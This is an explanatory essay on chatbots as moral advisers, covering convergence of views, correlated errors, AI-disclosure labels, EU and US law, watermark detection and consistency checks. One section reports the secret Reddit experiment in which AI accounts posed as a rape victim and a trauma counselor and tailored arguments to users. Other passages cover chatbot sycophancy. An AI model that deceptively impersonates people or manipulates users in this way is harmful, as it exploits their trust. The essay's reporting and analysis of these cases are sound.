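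Researchers know less about why the models are similar. Jiang and colleagues suggest that developers may use overlapping data or train on one another's output, but the companies don't publish enough detail to check. There is some evidence that training can push moral answers in a particular direction. In Cheung and colleagues' experiments with reworded dilemmas, Llama 3.1 leaned toward inaction and toward answering "no" only after its chatbot training. But this finding comes from one model and doesn't explain why models from different companies agree.

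### Do users become more alike?

People can follow an AI's advice without converging. In the first trolley experiment by Krügel and colleagues, ChatGPT argued for the sacrifice to some people and against it to others, which pulled them in opposite directions. For advice to bring people together, it has to pull them toward the same place. If two people both move a share $w$ of the way toward the same advice, then

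$$\text{new gap between them} = (1-w) \times \text{old gap}$$

In the laptop study, people moved on average about a ninth of the way toward the selfish option. If two people started 30 points apart on the slider and both moved by that share, they would end up about 27 points apart. But they could end up further apart if only one of them followed the advice.

Participants in *A phenomenon of AI-conformity* heard the same advice, and an AI that gave reasons influenced them nearly as much as a group of people did. On 12 of the 18 dilemmas, that advice went against the usual moral view. But the "AI" was a set of scripted recordings, whereas chatbot users ask about different problems in different words and so get less uniform advice.

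Rahman, Sadek and Desai (2026), in *Deflecting the Value Compass*, used real chatbots and measured convergence directly. They asked 200 US adults to advise people with real dilemmas, such as whether to take a better-paid job in another city when a partner prefers to stay. Three quarters of participants first discussed the dilemma with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, which had instructions not to recommend anything or promote any value. The rest read a fixed AI-written summary of the considerations.

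Afterward, the people who had chatted put more weight on personal interests, relative to social ones, than those who had read the summary. The difference was 0.31 to 0.43 points on a six-point scale, depending on the chatbot, and had almost disappeared by the next dilemma. In their advice, people reused words and ideas from their own conversations, but the researchers detected no convergence in their values or their advice. Chatting can shift people's values without making them more alike, because if everyone moves half a point in the same direction, they are as far apart as before.

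The study could have missed some convergence, though. Each group had only 50 people, and a change in the spread of views is harder to detect than a change in the average. People in the comparison group also read AI-written text, and those given the same dilemma read the same text, which may have made their views more alike too.

Chatbots instructed to take a side seem to have longer-lasting effects. Rahman and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which five-minute chats with such a chatbot shifted moral judgments for two weeks. In another, after people wrote with an AI that favored one side of a debate, their attitudes leaned the same way.

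### Does AI make people's writing more alike?

People also learn about each other's moral views from their writing, which AI can make more alike even if their beliefs stay the same. In *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions*, Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) asked 1,501 UK adults to write paragraphs about political proposals. An AI then wrote a version for them to edit until it reflected their opinion. They changed the AI version 23% of the time and preferred it to their own in 63% of cases.

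About 10,000 readers rated both versions without knowing which was which. The AI-assisted paragraphs got more similar ratings than the human ones on 22 of 29 measures, such as how confident the writer seemed. But writers also seemed more politically extreme in the AI-assisted versions, by 4.5 points on a 100-point scale. AI assistance may therefore make people sound more alike even as it makes their opinions seem further apart.

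Abdulhai and colleagues asked 100 people to write an essay on whether money leads to happiness, and let 55 of them use GPT-4o mini. The share of neutral essays was 69% higher among heavy users than among people without AI, and the heavy users' essays were also more alike. People who had access but used it little or not at all wrote essays similar to those of the group without AI. Participants chose how much to use the AI, so the heavy users may have had weaker opinions to begin with.

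The same researchers avoided this problem in a second test, in which three models edited 86 student essays about self-driving cars. The students' own revisions had changed the essays in many directions, but all three models moved them in a common direction. The models sometimes altered an essay's conclusion even when told only to correct the grammar.

The two teams' results may differ because the AI received different inputs. Röttger and colleagues gave it the writer's position, which it could state more forcefully, while an AI asked for an essay on an open question may survey both sides. Neither team measured whether the writers' beliefs had changed.

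### Could the effect build up?

Developers and researchers increasingly train new models on text from older ones, according to *The Homogenizing Effect of Large Language Models on Human Expression and Thought* (2025), a review that also says much about homogenization remains unknown. Models also learn from people's writing and feedback, so if earlier models have influenced those people, the new model will partly learn from its predecessors through them.

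*The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) models this loop mathematically, with many people and one AI trying to estimate the same quantity. Each person gathers some evidence and tells the AI what they think. The AI combines everyone's views and reports the result. People treat the report as independent evidence, although it partly reflects what they said themselves, so they count their own evidence twice. They then give the AI a more confident view, and the cycle repeats.

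Let $N-1$ be the number of people, $\lambda_1$ the weight that the AI gives to each person's view and $\lambda_2$ the weight that each person gives to the AI's. The group settles on a false answer if

$$(N-1)\,\lambda_1 \lambda_2 > 1$$

With 100 people and weights of 0.1, the product is exactly 1, so slightly more trust on either side would lead the group into error. The weight on each person's view may shrink as the number of people grows, so a billion users would not necessarily push the product above 1. The model also assumes that people never talk to each other or notice the double counting, and that there is a fact to discover, which some philosophers would deny about morality.

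Qiu and colleagues also simulated the loop with 100 artificial people who repeatedly consulted an AI authority about contested topics. On all four topics, the group's opinions clustered near one end of the range. But the same small model, GPT-4.1 Nano, played every person. One model's answers tend to be similar, so real people's views would probably converge less readily.

Their real-world evidence comes from 837,989 ChatGPT conversations with 167,062 users. They measured the variety of concepts related to morality, politics or religion in users' messages. Over about a year, variety fell in messages to GPT-4 but rose in messages to GPT-3.5 Turbo. On the main measure, the trend turned downward after each of three model updates. When the researchers followed heavy users and adjusted for other differences, all six measures pointed to a loss of variety after updates, but only two did so clearly.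 The researchers call this evidence preliminary.

It also concerns the subjects people raised, not the positions they took. Two users who both ask about abortion may hold opposite views, and a user who asks about something new may have the same moral outlook as before.

### When individuals gain and the group loses

Even good advice can make a group's judgment worse if too many people follow the same adviser. Suppose 1,001 people face a moral question with two possible answers, one of which is right. Each person judges independently and is right 60% of the time. About 600 of them will choose the right answer, and the number will almost never fall below the 501 needed for a majority.

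Now suppose that 500 of them copy an adviser that is right 80% of the time. Average accuracy rises to 70%. When the adviser is right, about 800 people are right, which is a majority. But when the adviser is wrong, all 500 copiers are wrong too, and only about 300 people are right. The majority is therefore right only about 80% of the time.

The trouble starts well before half the group copies. If a share $c$ copies and the adviser is wrong, the share of the whole group that is right is about $0.6(1-c)$. This falls below half when

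$$0.6(1-c) < 0.5, \quad \text{or} \quad c > \tfrac{1}{6}$$

| People copying | Average accuracy | Majority is right |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | Almost always |
| 100 | 62% | 99.9% |
| 167 (one sixth) | 63% | 90% |
| 200 | 64% | 82% |
| 500 | 70% | 80% |
| 1,001 | 80% | 80% |

Each person who copies the adviser is right more often than before, and Enoch's argument for deferring to a more reliable adviser would encourage them to copy. But decisions the group makes together, such as an election or a jury's verdict, get worse.

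*Language Models Agree With Each Other, Not With Readers* (2026) describes a more general result by Kleinberg and Raghavan, who showed that when many decision-makers use the same algorithm, their decisions as a group can get worse even if the algorithm is more accurate than any of them. The paper also describes an experiment by Doshi and Hauser that found a similar trade-off in fiction. Readers found individual stories more creative when the writers used ideas from AI, but the stories as a group became more alike.

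Using several advisers would help if they made different mistakes. If the 500 copiers split evenly between three advisers, each independently right 80% of the time, the majority would be right about 90% of the time. But Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions about future events, and found that their errors had an average correlation of 0.77. Some of that correlation is unavoidable, because all sensible forecasters are wrong in the same direction when something unlikely happens. Still, moving people from one chatbot to another may restore less independence than it seems to.

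Spiro also looked for signs that these errors had spread to people, using 179 questions that were open for forecasts both before and after ChatGPT's release. Human forecasts moved toward the models', but this could be because both were drawn toward what actually happened. The test had only a 23% chance of detecting an effect as small as the one it estimated. The forecasters were also more accurate than the models, so they had little reason to copy the models' forecasts.

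The majority example assumes that the moral question has a right answer and that people's errors were independent before they consulted the adviser. *The hybrid confirmation tree* (2026) states that majority voting generally works well only when individuals do better than chance and their errors aren't highly correlated. People with similar upbringings often make the same moral mistakes, so a real majority would be less reliable than the example suggests, and a shared adviser would reduce its reliability by less.

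AI help doesn't always make people's errors more alike. In *Tool and Trainer?* (2025), people diagnosing cancer with AI help were more accurate and shared fewer errors than those without it, so pooling their diagnoses brought a larger gain. They may have combined the AI's suggestions with their own judgment instead of copying them. Combining the two is harder with a moral recommendation if people can't check it.

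### Would more agreement be a bad thing?

Agreement can be progress. Slavery once had wide support and now has almost none, and few people would want the old diversity of opinion back. If each person in the majority example is instead right only 40% of the time, the majority is almost always wrong. If half then copy an adviser that is right 80% of the time, the majority becomes right about 80% of the time. Whether a shared adviser improves a society's moral judgment therefore depends on how good that judgment already was, which its members may be badly placed to assess.

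Ordinary discussion also makes people's views more alike. In *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection* (2026), people discussed policies such as work requirements for Medicaid, the US health program for people on low incomes. Discussion reduced the gap between the most extreme opinions in a group by 0.37 points on average, and by 0.56 points when an AI had first helped people to reflect. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) cites earlier research in which a single minute of discussion made small groups more accurate. Whether a loss of variety is a problem therefore depends partly on whether people converged because they heard good reasons or because they all deferred to the same source.

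People already share churches, schools and media, so AI may replace one common influence with another. It could even increase disagreement within a community. In a town where nearly everyone has the same religious outlook, a chatbot with secular leanings might introduce views that residents rarely hear. Views within the town would become more varied, but also more like those in other towns. But churches and newspapers differ from place to place, and the evidence suggests that chatbots differ much less.

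Appiah, whose advice column supplied the human answers in the experiments by Meincke and colleagues, has suggested that chatbots may be converging on a "cultural average". Knowledge at Wharton quotes Christian Terwiesch, one of the researchers, as saying that Appiah attributed the AI's success partly to its having found this average. Huang and colleagues' results are consistent with this, as the models' choices between values correlated at 0.99 with the average for the 47 Americans they studied. But Zhang and colleagues found that the models were off-center in a secular direction, so it matters whose average they reflect. Even a perfect average could narrow moral opinion, because if everyone adopted it, every minority view would disappear while the average stayed the same.

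Terwiesch is more hopeful, because users can ask a chatbot how a liberal, a conservative or the pope would see their problem. Models seem able to supply some of this variety. When Zhang and colleagues collected sets of four ordinary replies to a request, on average only 15% of the sets included a reply with traditional values. Asking a model for four replies that "represent diverse values" raised this to 60%. But someone asking whether to break a promise may not think to request four answers.

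Sycophancy could preserve differences too, because a chatbot that agrees with everyone leaves their disagreements in place. *Beyond the Monolithic Interface* (2026) nevertheless lists sycophancy among the causes of "manufactured consensus". People trust sycophantic chatbots more, which could make them readier to accept whatever else the chatbots tell them. Verdicts could also stay different while reasons converge. If one laptop seller wanted to keep the promise and another wanted to break it, a chatbot might support both by telling them that the choice is theirs and that they should respect their own needs. They would still disagree about the promise, but perhaps neither would think to mention the uncle.

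## Does telling people that the advice came from an AI help?

Disclosure tells people what they are dealing with and can make it easier to hold someone responsible for bad advice. But it doesn't reliably make people less likely to follow the advice, which is probably what people most often hope it will do. In experiments, people who learn that an AI wrote something usually think less of the author, though the text often influences them about as much as before.

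### Three reasons to disclose

Suppose the laptop seller describes the problem in a website's chat window, and a chatbot called "Sam" replies that a promise to an uncle isn't binding. Why should anyone tell the seller that Sam is a chatbot?

One reason to tell the seller that the advice came from an AI is that they may have a right to know. They may have mentioned the uncle's debts or an old family quarrel because they thought a person was listening. They could reasonably feel deceived if they found out later, even if the advice was excellent.

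The seller may also trust Sam too much. Someone who takes Sam for an experienced adviser might check the advice more carefully after learning that it came from a chatbot.

Finally, somebody should be accountable for the advice. If Sam were a person, the seller could complain to Sam or to Sam's manager. With a chatbot, the responsible party may be the company that built it or the one that put it on the website. An "AI-generated" label does little to show the seller who is responsible unless it also names someone.

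Experiments can test whether labels reduce misplaced trust, but the other two reasons for labeling would still hold if they didn't. Patients, for example, are entitled to know that a trainee will operate on them, even if knowing never changes anyone's decision.

### What labels do to people's opinions

Osborne and Bailey (2025), in *Me vs. the machine?*, asked ChatGPT and 95 online workers for advice on a dating problem. Readers who didn't know the sources rated ChatGPT's advice higher for authenticity, effectiveness and quality. They then showed ChatGPT's advice to new readers, telling some that ChatGPT had written it and others that an online worker had. Attributing the advice to ChatGPT lowered its ratings by 0.59 standard deviations for authenticity, 0.45 for effectiveness and 0.30 for quality. It also made readers less inclined to recommend following the advice, by about a third of a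 standard deviation.

Advice labelled as ChatGPT's scored clearly lower than the workers' own advice only on authenticity. It averaged 5.30 for effectiveness and 5.41 for quality, while the workers' advice averaged 5.23 and 4.98 among readers who didn't know the source. These were different groups of readers, so the comparison is rough.

The false human label could also have caused some of the gap by making the advice look better. *People devalue generative AI's competence but not its advice* (Böhm, Jörling and colleagues, 2023) could separate the two effects because some participants saw no label. In the first experiment, 1,003 Americans read a recommendation by ChatGPT or a human expert on a problem such as fake news or pandemic preparedness. Telling participants that an AI had written it lowered their rating of the author's competence from 5.35 to 4.95 on a seven-point scale, while telling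 them that a human expert had written it made no clear difference.

Yet people rated the recommendation itself about the same with or without the label, and the test was precise enough to rule out even a small effect. Two more experiments, with 1,301 people in total, found similar results for advice on personal goals such as quitting smoking or saving money. One sentence in the paper's methods seems to say that participants in the disclosed groups didn't know who wrote the advice when they rated it, which would make this result trivial. But that sentence conflicts with the rest of the description and is probably a mistake.

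Böhm and colleagues also asked whether people intended to follow the advice on personal goals. The label made no clear difference, but this time the researchers couldn't rule out a small drop. The evidence therefore supports their title better on what people think of AI advice than on whether they would act on it.

The topic may explain why readers marked down dating advice but not advice about saving money. When Osborne and Bailey asked people whom they would rather consult, on a scale from 0 (an AI) to 100 (a person), the average was 81 for relationships and 46 for technology. Advice on whether to forgive a brother is probably closer to relationship advice, so an AI label might lower people's opinion of it more than Böhm and colleagues' results suggest.

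### Do labels make advice less persuasive?

Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025), in *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, measured whether people changed their minds. They had GPT-4o write messages supporting four policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. Each of 1,601 Americans rated their support for one policy, read the message about it, and rated their support again. Some messages were labeled as written by an expert AI model, some as written by a human policy expert, and the rest had no label.

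On average, the messages raised support by 9.7 points on a 100-point scale. The AI label made no detectable difference compared with no label, with a margin of error of about 1.8 points either way. The label could have reduced the effect a little, but it is unlikely to have reduced it by as much as a fifth. People also didn't judge the labelled messages less accurate. Of those who saw the label, 95% believed it, so the lack of a detectable difference wasn't because people ignored it.

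The AI label may have had a small effect compared with the human label. Among people who believed the label they saw, the AI version was 1.8 points less persuasive, a difference that just missed statistical significance. Older participants responded less to the AI label than to the human one. The researchers also called the model an "expert" and deliberately chose policies on which few people had firm views, so the results may not carry over to moral questions that people care about.

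Earlier results were mixed. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of the research, describes an experiment by Teigen and colleagues in which people judged arguments less persuasive when the label said an AI had written them. But these judgments don't measure how much the arguments changed people's minds.

The results of experiments on moral behavior and judgment are mostly similar to those of Gallegos and colleagues. In the die-roll experiment, people who knew that the encouragement to lie came from an AI lied as much as people who didn't know. In the trolley experiments by Krügel and colleagues, advice attributed to ChatGPT still had a large influence, though perhaps somewhat less than advice attributed to a moral adviser.

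A likely explanation is that people judge advice separately from its source, as Aydin and Malle suggested for similar results. A label shows where the advice came from but not whether it is good.

### Could a label make people reject good advice?

Even if labels did reduce the influence of AI advice, they wouldn't necessarily improve people's judgment. If a label made people 10% less likely to follow AI advice, whether good or bad, they would reject more good advice along with the bad. To improve their judgment, the label would have to make them more suspicious of bad advice than of good.

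Landrum, Verma and Kehrberg (2026), in *Trusting Generative AI for Health Advice*, found that attributing accurate advice to an AI can make it seem less credible. They showed 1,502 US adults conversations in which a patient got advice from a human nurse, an "AI nurse" or ChatGPT, with the same wording for each source. Some of the advice was accurate but surprising, such as treating chest discomfort as acid reflux when a heart attack was unlikely. Participants found advice from either AI less credible than the nurse's, and the gap was about as large for surprising advice as for advice that matched common sense. The source also made a difference when the patient was deciding whether to freeze her eggs, a case the researchers chose because it was morally sensitive.

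It may be sensible to prefer the nurse's advice, since a nurse can lose their license. The effect was also modest. When participants rated how far the patient should take the advice, they gave it 3.36 out of 4 if it came from the nurse and about 3.2 if it came from an AI.

| Experiment | Comparison | Opinion of the author or advice | Readiness to follow or agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Osborne and Bailey | ChatGPT or an online worker | Lower for ChatGPT on all three ratings | Less inclined to recommend following it |
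| Böhm and colleagues | AI label or none | Author less competent, advice about the same | No clear difference, but a small drop is possible |
| Gallegos and colleagues | AI label or none | Advice about as accurate | No detectable difference in changed opinions |
| Landrum and colleagues | An AI or a human nurse | Lower for either AI | Slightly lower for either AI |

Only Gallegos and colleagues measured whether people changed their minds. None of the four experiments compared sound with unsound advice, so they can't show whether labels help people tell the two apart.

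Labels may do more good over time, because people can learn from experience with AI advice only if they know which advice came from an AI. In their last experiment, Böhm and colleagues had 1,004 people rate one recommendation by ChatGPT and one by a human expert without knowing which was which. Half then learned who had written each. When everyone chose an adviser for a new problem, 32% of the informed group picked the AI, compared with 23% of the others. The informed people who had preferred the AI's recommendation were the most likely to choose the AI.

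### The secret experiment on ChangeMyView

People on the Reddit forum r/ChangeMyView post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. If a reply changes their mind, they award its writer a "delta". In April 2025 the forum's moderators revealed that researchers at the University of Zurich had secretly been using AI accounts to argue with its users.

The Decoder's *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users, scrapped study after backlash* reports that the accounts posted 1,783 comments over about four months. Some comments came from a version of the AI that tailored its arguments to each user's age, gender and politics, which it inferred from that person's past posts. Some accounts used invented life stories, with one posing as a rape victim and another as a trauma counselor, according to Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns*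 (2025). The instructions to the AI falsely stated that the users had given informed consent.

The accounts earned 137 deltas. In their draft, the researchers reported success rates of 18% for the tailored comments and 17% for a generic version, against about 3% for human users. They must have used a different count for these rates, since 137 deltas for 1,783 comments is only 8%. They also wrote in the draft that users never raised concerns that an AI might have written the comments, according to Live Science's *AI researchers ran a secret experiment on Reddit users*. But Reddit hid the posts of 21 of the original 34 accounts within two weeks, apparently because its systems had flagged them.

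The experiment had no group that knew about the AI, so it can't show how much the secrecy contributed. But a label would surely have weakened some of the comments. One account argued against a ban on paid surrogacy by claiming to have been a surrogate mother, and that argument fails once readers know an AI wrote it. The messages in Gallegos and colleagues' experiment relied on evidence and expert endorsement, which a label doesn't undermine. They expect labels to matter more for personal, human-sounding appeals, and moral advice often takes that form ("when my own father was ill, I…").

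The moderators told the forum's 3.8 million users about the experiment, filed a complaint and asked the university to block publication. Reddit's chief legal officer, Ben Lee, called the experiment "improper and highly unethical" (Ho, 2025, *Reddit slams 'unethical experiment' that deployed secret AI bots in forum*). Reddit also banned all the accounts used in it, according to 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing Formal Legal Demands Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*.

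The university's ethics committee had advised the researchers beforehand to inform participants as much as possible and to follow the platform's rules. The advice wasn't binding, and the researchers didn't follow it, according to Retraction Watch's *AI-Reddit study leader gets warning*. The lead researcher got a formal warning, and the committee planned stricter reviews. But the university judged the risks to users minimal and declined to block publication. The researchers then decided not to publish.

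The researchers defended the secrecy by saying that people behave differently when they know someone is trying to persuade them, and that bad actors wouldn't announce themselves either. That is a fair point about measurement, but it doesn't address the users' complaint. Logan MacGregor, a moderator, told Ho that he felt violated. He had joined the forum because it was a place for people to exchange ideas. The researchers may have wronged him even if the risk of trauma was low.

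Users who suspect that they are arguing with bots may stop taking part, which would also harm the forum as a whole. *How Far Did They Go?* (2026), an analysis of the comments, suggests that future research guidelines may need to include consulting the community and disclosing AI authorship. *LLM-Based Bot Broadens the Range of Arguments in Online Discussions* (Vuk, Sarasua and Gilardi, 2025) found that a bot brought a wider range of arguments into discussions even when the researchers disclosed that it was an AI.

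### What the law requires

Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act has required several kinds of disclosure since 2 August 2026. Goodwin's *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026) explains that a July amendment, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), postponed the rules for high-risk AI systems to December 2027 but not the main transparency duties.

The exception was the duty to mark AI-generated content so that software can detect it. Taylor Wessing's *The EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) describes a political deal in May that moved that deadline to 2 December 2026. According to the software company Usercentrics, the final text gave the extra time only to systems already on the market.

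Three of the duties are relevant to advice. The table is based on the European Commission's non-binding *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026).

| Duty | Who has it | Main exception for advice |
|---|---|---|
| Tell people that they are interacting with an AI | The provider of the system | It is obvious |
| Mark AI-generated text so that software can detect it | The provider of the system | The AI only helped with standard editing |
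| Label published AI text on matters of public interest | The organization or professional using the system | A person has reviewed the text and someone takes editorial responsibility |

Under the guidelines, one prominent notice at the start is usually enough to tell people that they are talking to an AI. Calling the chatbot "Sam" or "your assistant" wouldn't be clear enough, and neither would a notice buried in the terms and conditions. Riskier settings, such as health or financial advice and conversations with people in distress, are likely to need reminders. Moral advice isn't listed among these settings, though someone agonizing over a marriage might well count as distressed.

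The Commission says the purposes of requiring AI disclosure include avoiding overreliance and helping people calibrate their trust. The experiments support these purposes less than they support the simpler one of letting people know they are dealing with an AI.

US rules vary by state and are often narrower. A 2018 California law bans using a bot to deceive people about its artificial identity in order to sell them something or influence their vote. A 2025 California law requires companion chatbots to identify themselves if a reasonable person might take them for human. Maine passed a similar rule in 2025 for chatbots that deal with consumers. These laws cover chatbots that talk to people directly, so they don't help when a person passes on a chatbot's advice.

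### When a person passes the advice on

Suppose the seller asks a friend about the uncle, and the friend pastes the question into ChatGPT and sends back the answer as their own. European law doesn't require the friend to disclose that the answer came from an AI, because the seller never interacted with the AI and the EU AI Act exempts people who use AI for purely personal purposes.

A columnist who prints an AI's answer is acting in a professional capacity, but the duty to label AI-written text covers only matters of public interest, and a promise to an uncle probably isn't one. Even a column on assisted dying would be exempt if an editor had properly reviewed it and the newspaper took responsibility for it. A priest who emails AI-written advice to a parishioner isn't publishing it. The guidelines exclude a consultant's AI-written advice to a client from the duty, and the priest's email looks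 similar.

The exemption for edited text makes sense if the aim is to hold someone responsible, because readers know whom to blame. But it doesn't help readers who want to know whether Appiah or a chatbot came up with the advice. In the friend's case, misplaced trust is the bigger concern. The seller may give the advice extra weight because this friend knows the uncle and has been right before, although none of that went into the AI's answer.

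Hidden AI advice can also make one opinion look like several. Suppose the seller starts out undecided and asks three friends, each of whom is independently right 70% of the time. If all three say to keep the promise, the chance that they are right is

$$\frac{0.7^3}{0.7^3 + 0.3^3} \approx 0.93$$

But if all three pasted the same chatbot's answer, and the chatbot is right 70% of the time, the chance that the answer is right is still only 70%. The seller would feel far surer than they should, and a label on the chatbot's website wouldn't warn them.

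Labels on other AI text could even make this worse, because people who get used to seeing them may assume that a person did the thinking behind any text without one.

### Could watermarks or detectors close the gap?

Rules that require AI providers to mark generated text could close part of the disclosure gap, because they apply even when the user has no duty to disclose anything. If a friend pastes AI advice into a message, the text could still carry a mark, and providers must also provide a way to detect it.

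Marks stored in a file's hidden data usually vanish when someone copies the text. A watermark in the wording can survive copying. In one common design, a secret rule divides the possible next words into two halves at each step, and the model leans toward one half. Ordinary writing uses favored words about 50% of the time. If $g$ of a message's $n$ words are favored, the detector calculates how far that is from chance:

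$$z = \frac{g - n/2}{\sqrt{n}/2}$$

Suppose the watermark raises the share of favored words to 70%. A 200-word answer would typically score 5.7, which human writing almost never reaches by chance. A 25-word text message would score only 2, and about one in 45 human messages of that length would score at least that high. If the friend rewrote half of the 200 words, the score would fall to about 2.8. Someone could also run an open model on their own computer with the watermark switched off.

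Without a watermark, detectors have to rely on style. Like the forum moderator who deletes posts that look like AI, they may flag mostly human text when AI text is rare. A false accusation would be particularly unpleasant between friends. The seller would also have to be suspicious enough to run a friend's message through a detector.

Even a perfect detector could only identify who chose the words, not who made the judgment. One friend might think hard about the uncle, decide that the promise matters, and ask ChatGPT only to phrase the message kindly. The detector would flag that message. Another might ask ChatGPT what to say and reply, "Keep your promise." No detector could find signs of AI in those three words, though the judgment came entirely from the AI. The seller would learn more by asking each friend how they reached their view.

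## How can people give the advice the weight it deserves?

People can find some of an adviser's faults without knowing the right answer, mainly by asking the same question in different words. They can also ask for advice that leaves more of the thinking to them. The rewording check relies on simple arithmetic. Experiments on moral questions mostly support the other remedies only indirectly, and some of the evidence comes from factual tasks, where people can find out who was right.

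### When someone can check the answers

Suppose the laptop seller guesses that the laptop would fetch $260 online, and a chatbot estimates $300. Past sales show that the seller's guesses are typically off by $40 and the chatbot's by $20. If their errors are independent, and neither tends to guess too high or too low, the weight on the chatbot's estimate that gives the smallest expected squared error is

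$$w = \frac{40^2}{40^2 + 20^2} = 0.8$$

The seller should move 80% of the way toward the chatbot's figure of $300, to $292. Moving only 30% of the way would give the advice too little weight, and adopting the full $300 would give it slightly too much.

On tasks like this, people more often give advice too little weight than too much. In the research that Krügel and colleagues review, people who got advice on an estimate revised it but stuck too closely to their first guess. A remedy that only made people more suspicious of advice would make this worse.

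An adviser can also help by showing which of its answers to trust. If it rains on 70% of the days when a forecaster gives a 70% chance of rain, you know how seriously to take the next forecast. But no later event will show the seller whether it was right to break the promise to the uncle.

### Asking again in different words

The seller can still count how often the adviser contradicts itself. Suppose they put the dilemma to a chatbot in 100 different wordings, each in a fresh conversation, and it recommends keeping the promise 70 times and breaking it 30 times. The chatbot was right 70% of the time if the seller should keep the promise and 30% of the time if they should break it, so its accuracy was at most 70%.

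If a share $q$ of the answers favor one option, then

$$\text{accuracy} \le \max(q,\ 1-q)$$

| Split of answers | Right at most | Right at least |
|---|---|---|
| 50–50 | 50% | 50% |
| 70–30 | 70% | 30% |
| 90–10 | 90% | 10% |
| 100–0 | 100% | 0% |

The seller learns least about the adviser from the result in the bottom row. A chatbot that always gives the same answer may be consistently right or consistently wrong, so the check can give the seller a reason to trust an adviser less but can never prove that it deserves more trust.

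For a set of dilemmas, the limit on a model's accuracy is the average of its limits on the individual dilemmas. In the injured deer experiment, the smaller Gemma model favored the same outcome in both versions only 44% of the time. In the other 56% of pairs, one of its two answers had to be wrong, so it was right at most 44% + 28% = 72% of the time. This assumes that killing the deer and letting it die are morally equivalent, which some philosophers would deny.

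A limit like this can be enough to decide whether to defer. Suppose the seller has good reason to think they judge such dilemmas correctly 75% of the time. An adviser that is right at most 72% of the time shouldn't overrule them, and they can work this out without knowing the correct answer to any of the dilemmas. But they should try the rewordings on themselves too, since their own answers may also change. Krügel and colleagues compare following ChatGPT's moral advice to "the toss of a potentially unfair coin", and some people's unaided judgment may not be much more consistent.

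The check works only if the rewordings all describe the same dilemma, because a version that adds that the uncle is poor could justify a different answer. It also needs more than a few rewordings. An adviser that flipped a fair coin would split ten answers 7–3 or more unevenly about a third of the time, so it could easily look more consistent than it is.

For a quarrel, a quicker test is to describe it to the chatbot once from each side. If the chatbot tells the seller that breaking the promise is fine, but tells someone writing as the uncle that breaking it is a betrayal, it is probably agreeing with whoever is asking. Both accounts have to contain the same facts, which is hard when you are angry.

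### Stated doubt and visible disagreement

An adviser could say how sure it is. According to the research that Krügel and colleagues review, people take confidence as a sign of expertise, so an admission of doubt should reduce the weight they give the advice. This helps only if the adviser expresses doubt when its advice is more likely to be wrong.

On contested moral questions, where researchers can't compare a model's confidence with its accuracy, they could check whether it expresses more doubt when its answers change with the wording or when people disagree. It is discouraging that some models hardly ever chose to flip a coin when deciding which patient should get a kidney.

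Doubt is also more useful when it concerns a fact the seller can find out, as in "My advice would change if your uncle knew what the laptop was worth." A general caution such as "This is a complex situation" gives the seller nothing to check.

Another option is to show how people or moral traditions disagree. A reader who learns that thoughtful people are divided is less likely to mistake one chatbot's verdict for the only sensible view. But models can misjudge the disagreement. In the comparison with Reddit users, models drew on a narrower set of values than the users did, so survey results would be safer than a model's summary.

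Survey results can also put pressure on people. If the seller keeps the promise because a survey found that 80% of people would, they have deferred to a crowd instead of a chatbot. Most people may share the same mistake, so the 80% figure isn't the probability that keeping the promise is right.

An adviser could also argue both sides. That would make an omission harder to hide, because the adviser would have to mention the uncle when arguing for keeping the promise. The reversed trolley judgments in Japan showed that hearing only one side is risky, although that experiment didn't test a balanced reply.

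Giving both sides of a question equal space may wrongly suggest that they are equally strong. Someone looking for permission can also pick the side they like. Cheng and colleagues found that participants tended to read neutral replies as approval, so a person who owes an apology could take a balanced answer to mean that they don't.

### Readers who don't weigh the reasons

All these remedies give people more to consider, but that may not help much, since reasons made no detectable difference in the laptop and trolley experiments. Readers who barely respond to good reasons may not notice weak ones unless the reasoning is absurd.

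Explanations can even do harm. Park and colleagues cite research in which explanations made people more likely to accept an AI's answer whether or not it was correct, though the tasks in that research had known answers. They also cite work showing that people examine an AI's reasoning less closely when they agree with its conclusion.

People also can't protect themselves by checking that the adviser shares their values. In an example from Park and colleagues, a parent has to choose between a promotion and more time with their children. One adviser recommends turning the promotion down because being present is how you care for your children, while another recommends taking it because the money will help you care for them. A parent who puts family first could find either reason persuasive.

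Such arguments are easy to produce. For each of eight dilemmas, the researchers prepared a clear argument for each decision from each of the two competing values. They kept only dilemmas for which human checkers could identify the recommendation and the value at least 85% of the time. A better test of an argument is to ask the chatbot to argue for the opposite recommendation from the same value. If the new argument is just as convincing, that value doesn't settle the question, and the decision has to rest on something else.

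### Getting people to judge first

People could write down their own answer and their main reason for it before they read any advice. They could then compare the advice with what they wrote, and would find it harder to believe afterward that they had held the adviser's view all along. Participants in the first trolley experiment seem to have made that mistake.

Making a judgment before seeing advice may reduce the advice's influence. Advice had less influence in the laptop studies, where people judged first, than in the trolley experiments, where they didn't. But the studies also used different dilemmas and measured influence differently, so this comparison is weak evidence.

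Answering first may also reduce the advice's influence without helping people judge how much weight it deserves. If people cling to their first guesses about prices, they may cling to a first moral judgment too, especially one that suits them. A seller who has written "sell it online" may spend the rest of the conversation defending that answer. Writing down what would change their mind could help. They would also be wise not to show the chatbot their answer, because it might simply agree.

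In 2020, Francisco Lara and Jan Deckers proposed a more ambitious idea, a "Socratic" assistant that asks questions instead of answering them. It might ask the seller why they made the promise, whether they would break it for an extra $5, and what they would think if the uncle had done the same to them. *Large language model attributes and perceived moral agency of artificial moral advisors* describes the aim as helping users to challenge their assumptions and reason independently. An adviser that succeeded would give people some of the understanding that Hills thinks they lack when they defer.

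An adviser that only asks questions can still influence people. In the experiment by Rahman and colleagues, even chatbots instructed not to recommend anything briefly shifted people's values. "What do you need here?" and "What does your uncle expect of you?" are both fair questions, but an adviser that asks only the first steers the conversation toward the person's own needs.

AI-guided reflection did bring people's views closer together in the study of group discussions, but closer views aren't necessarily better ones.

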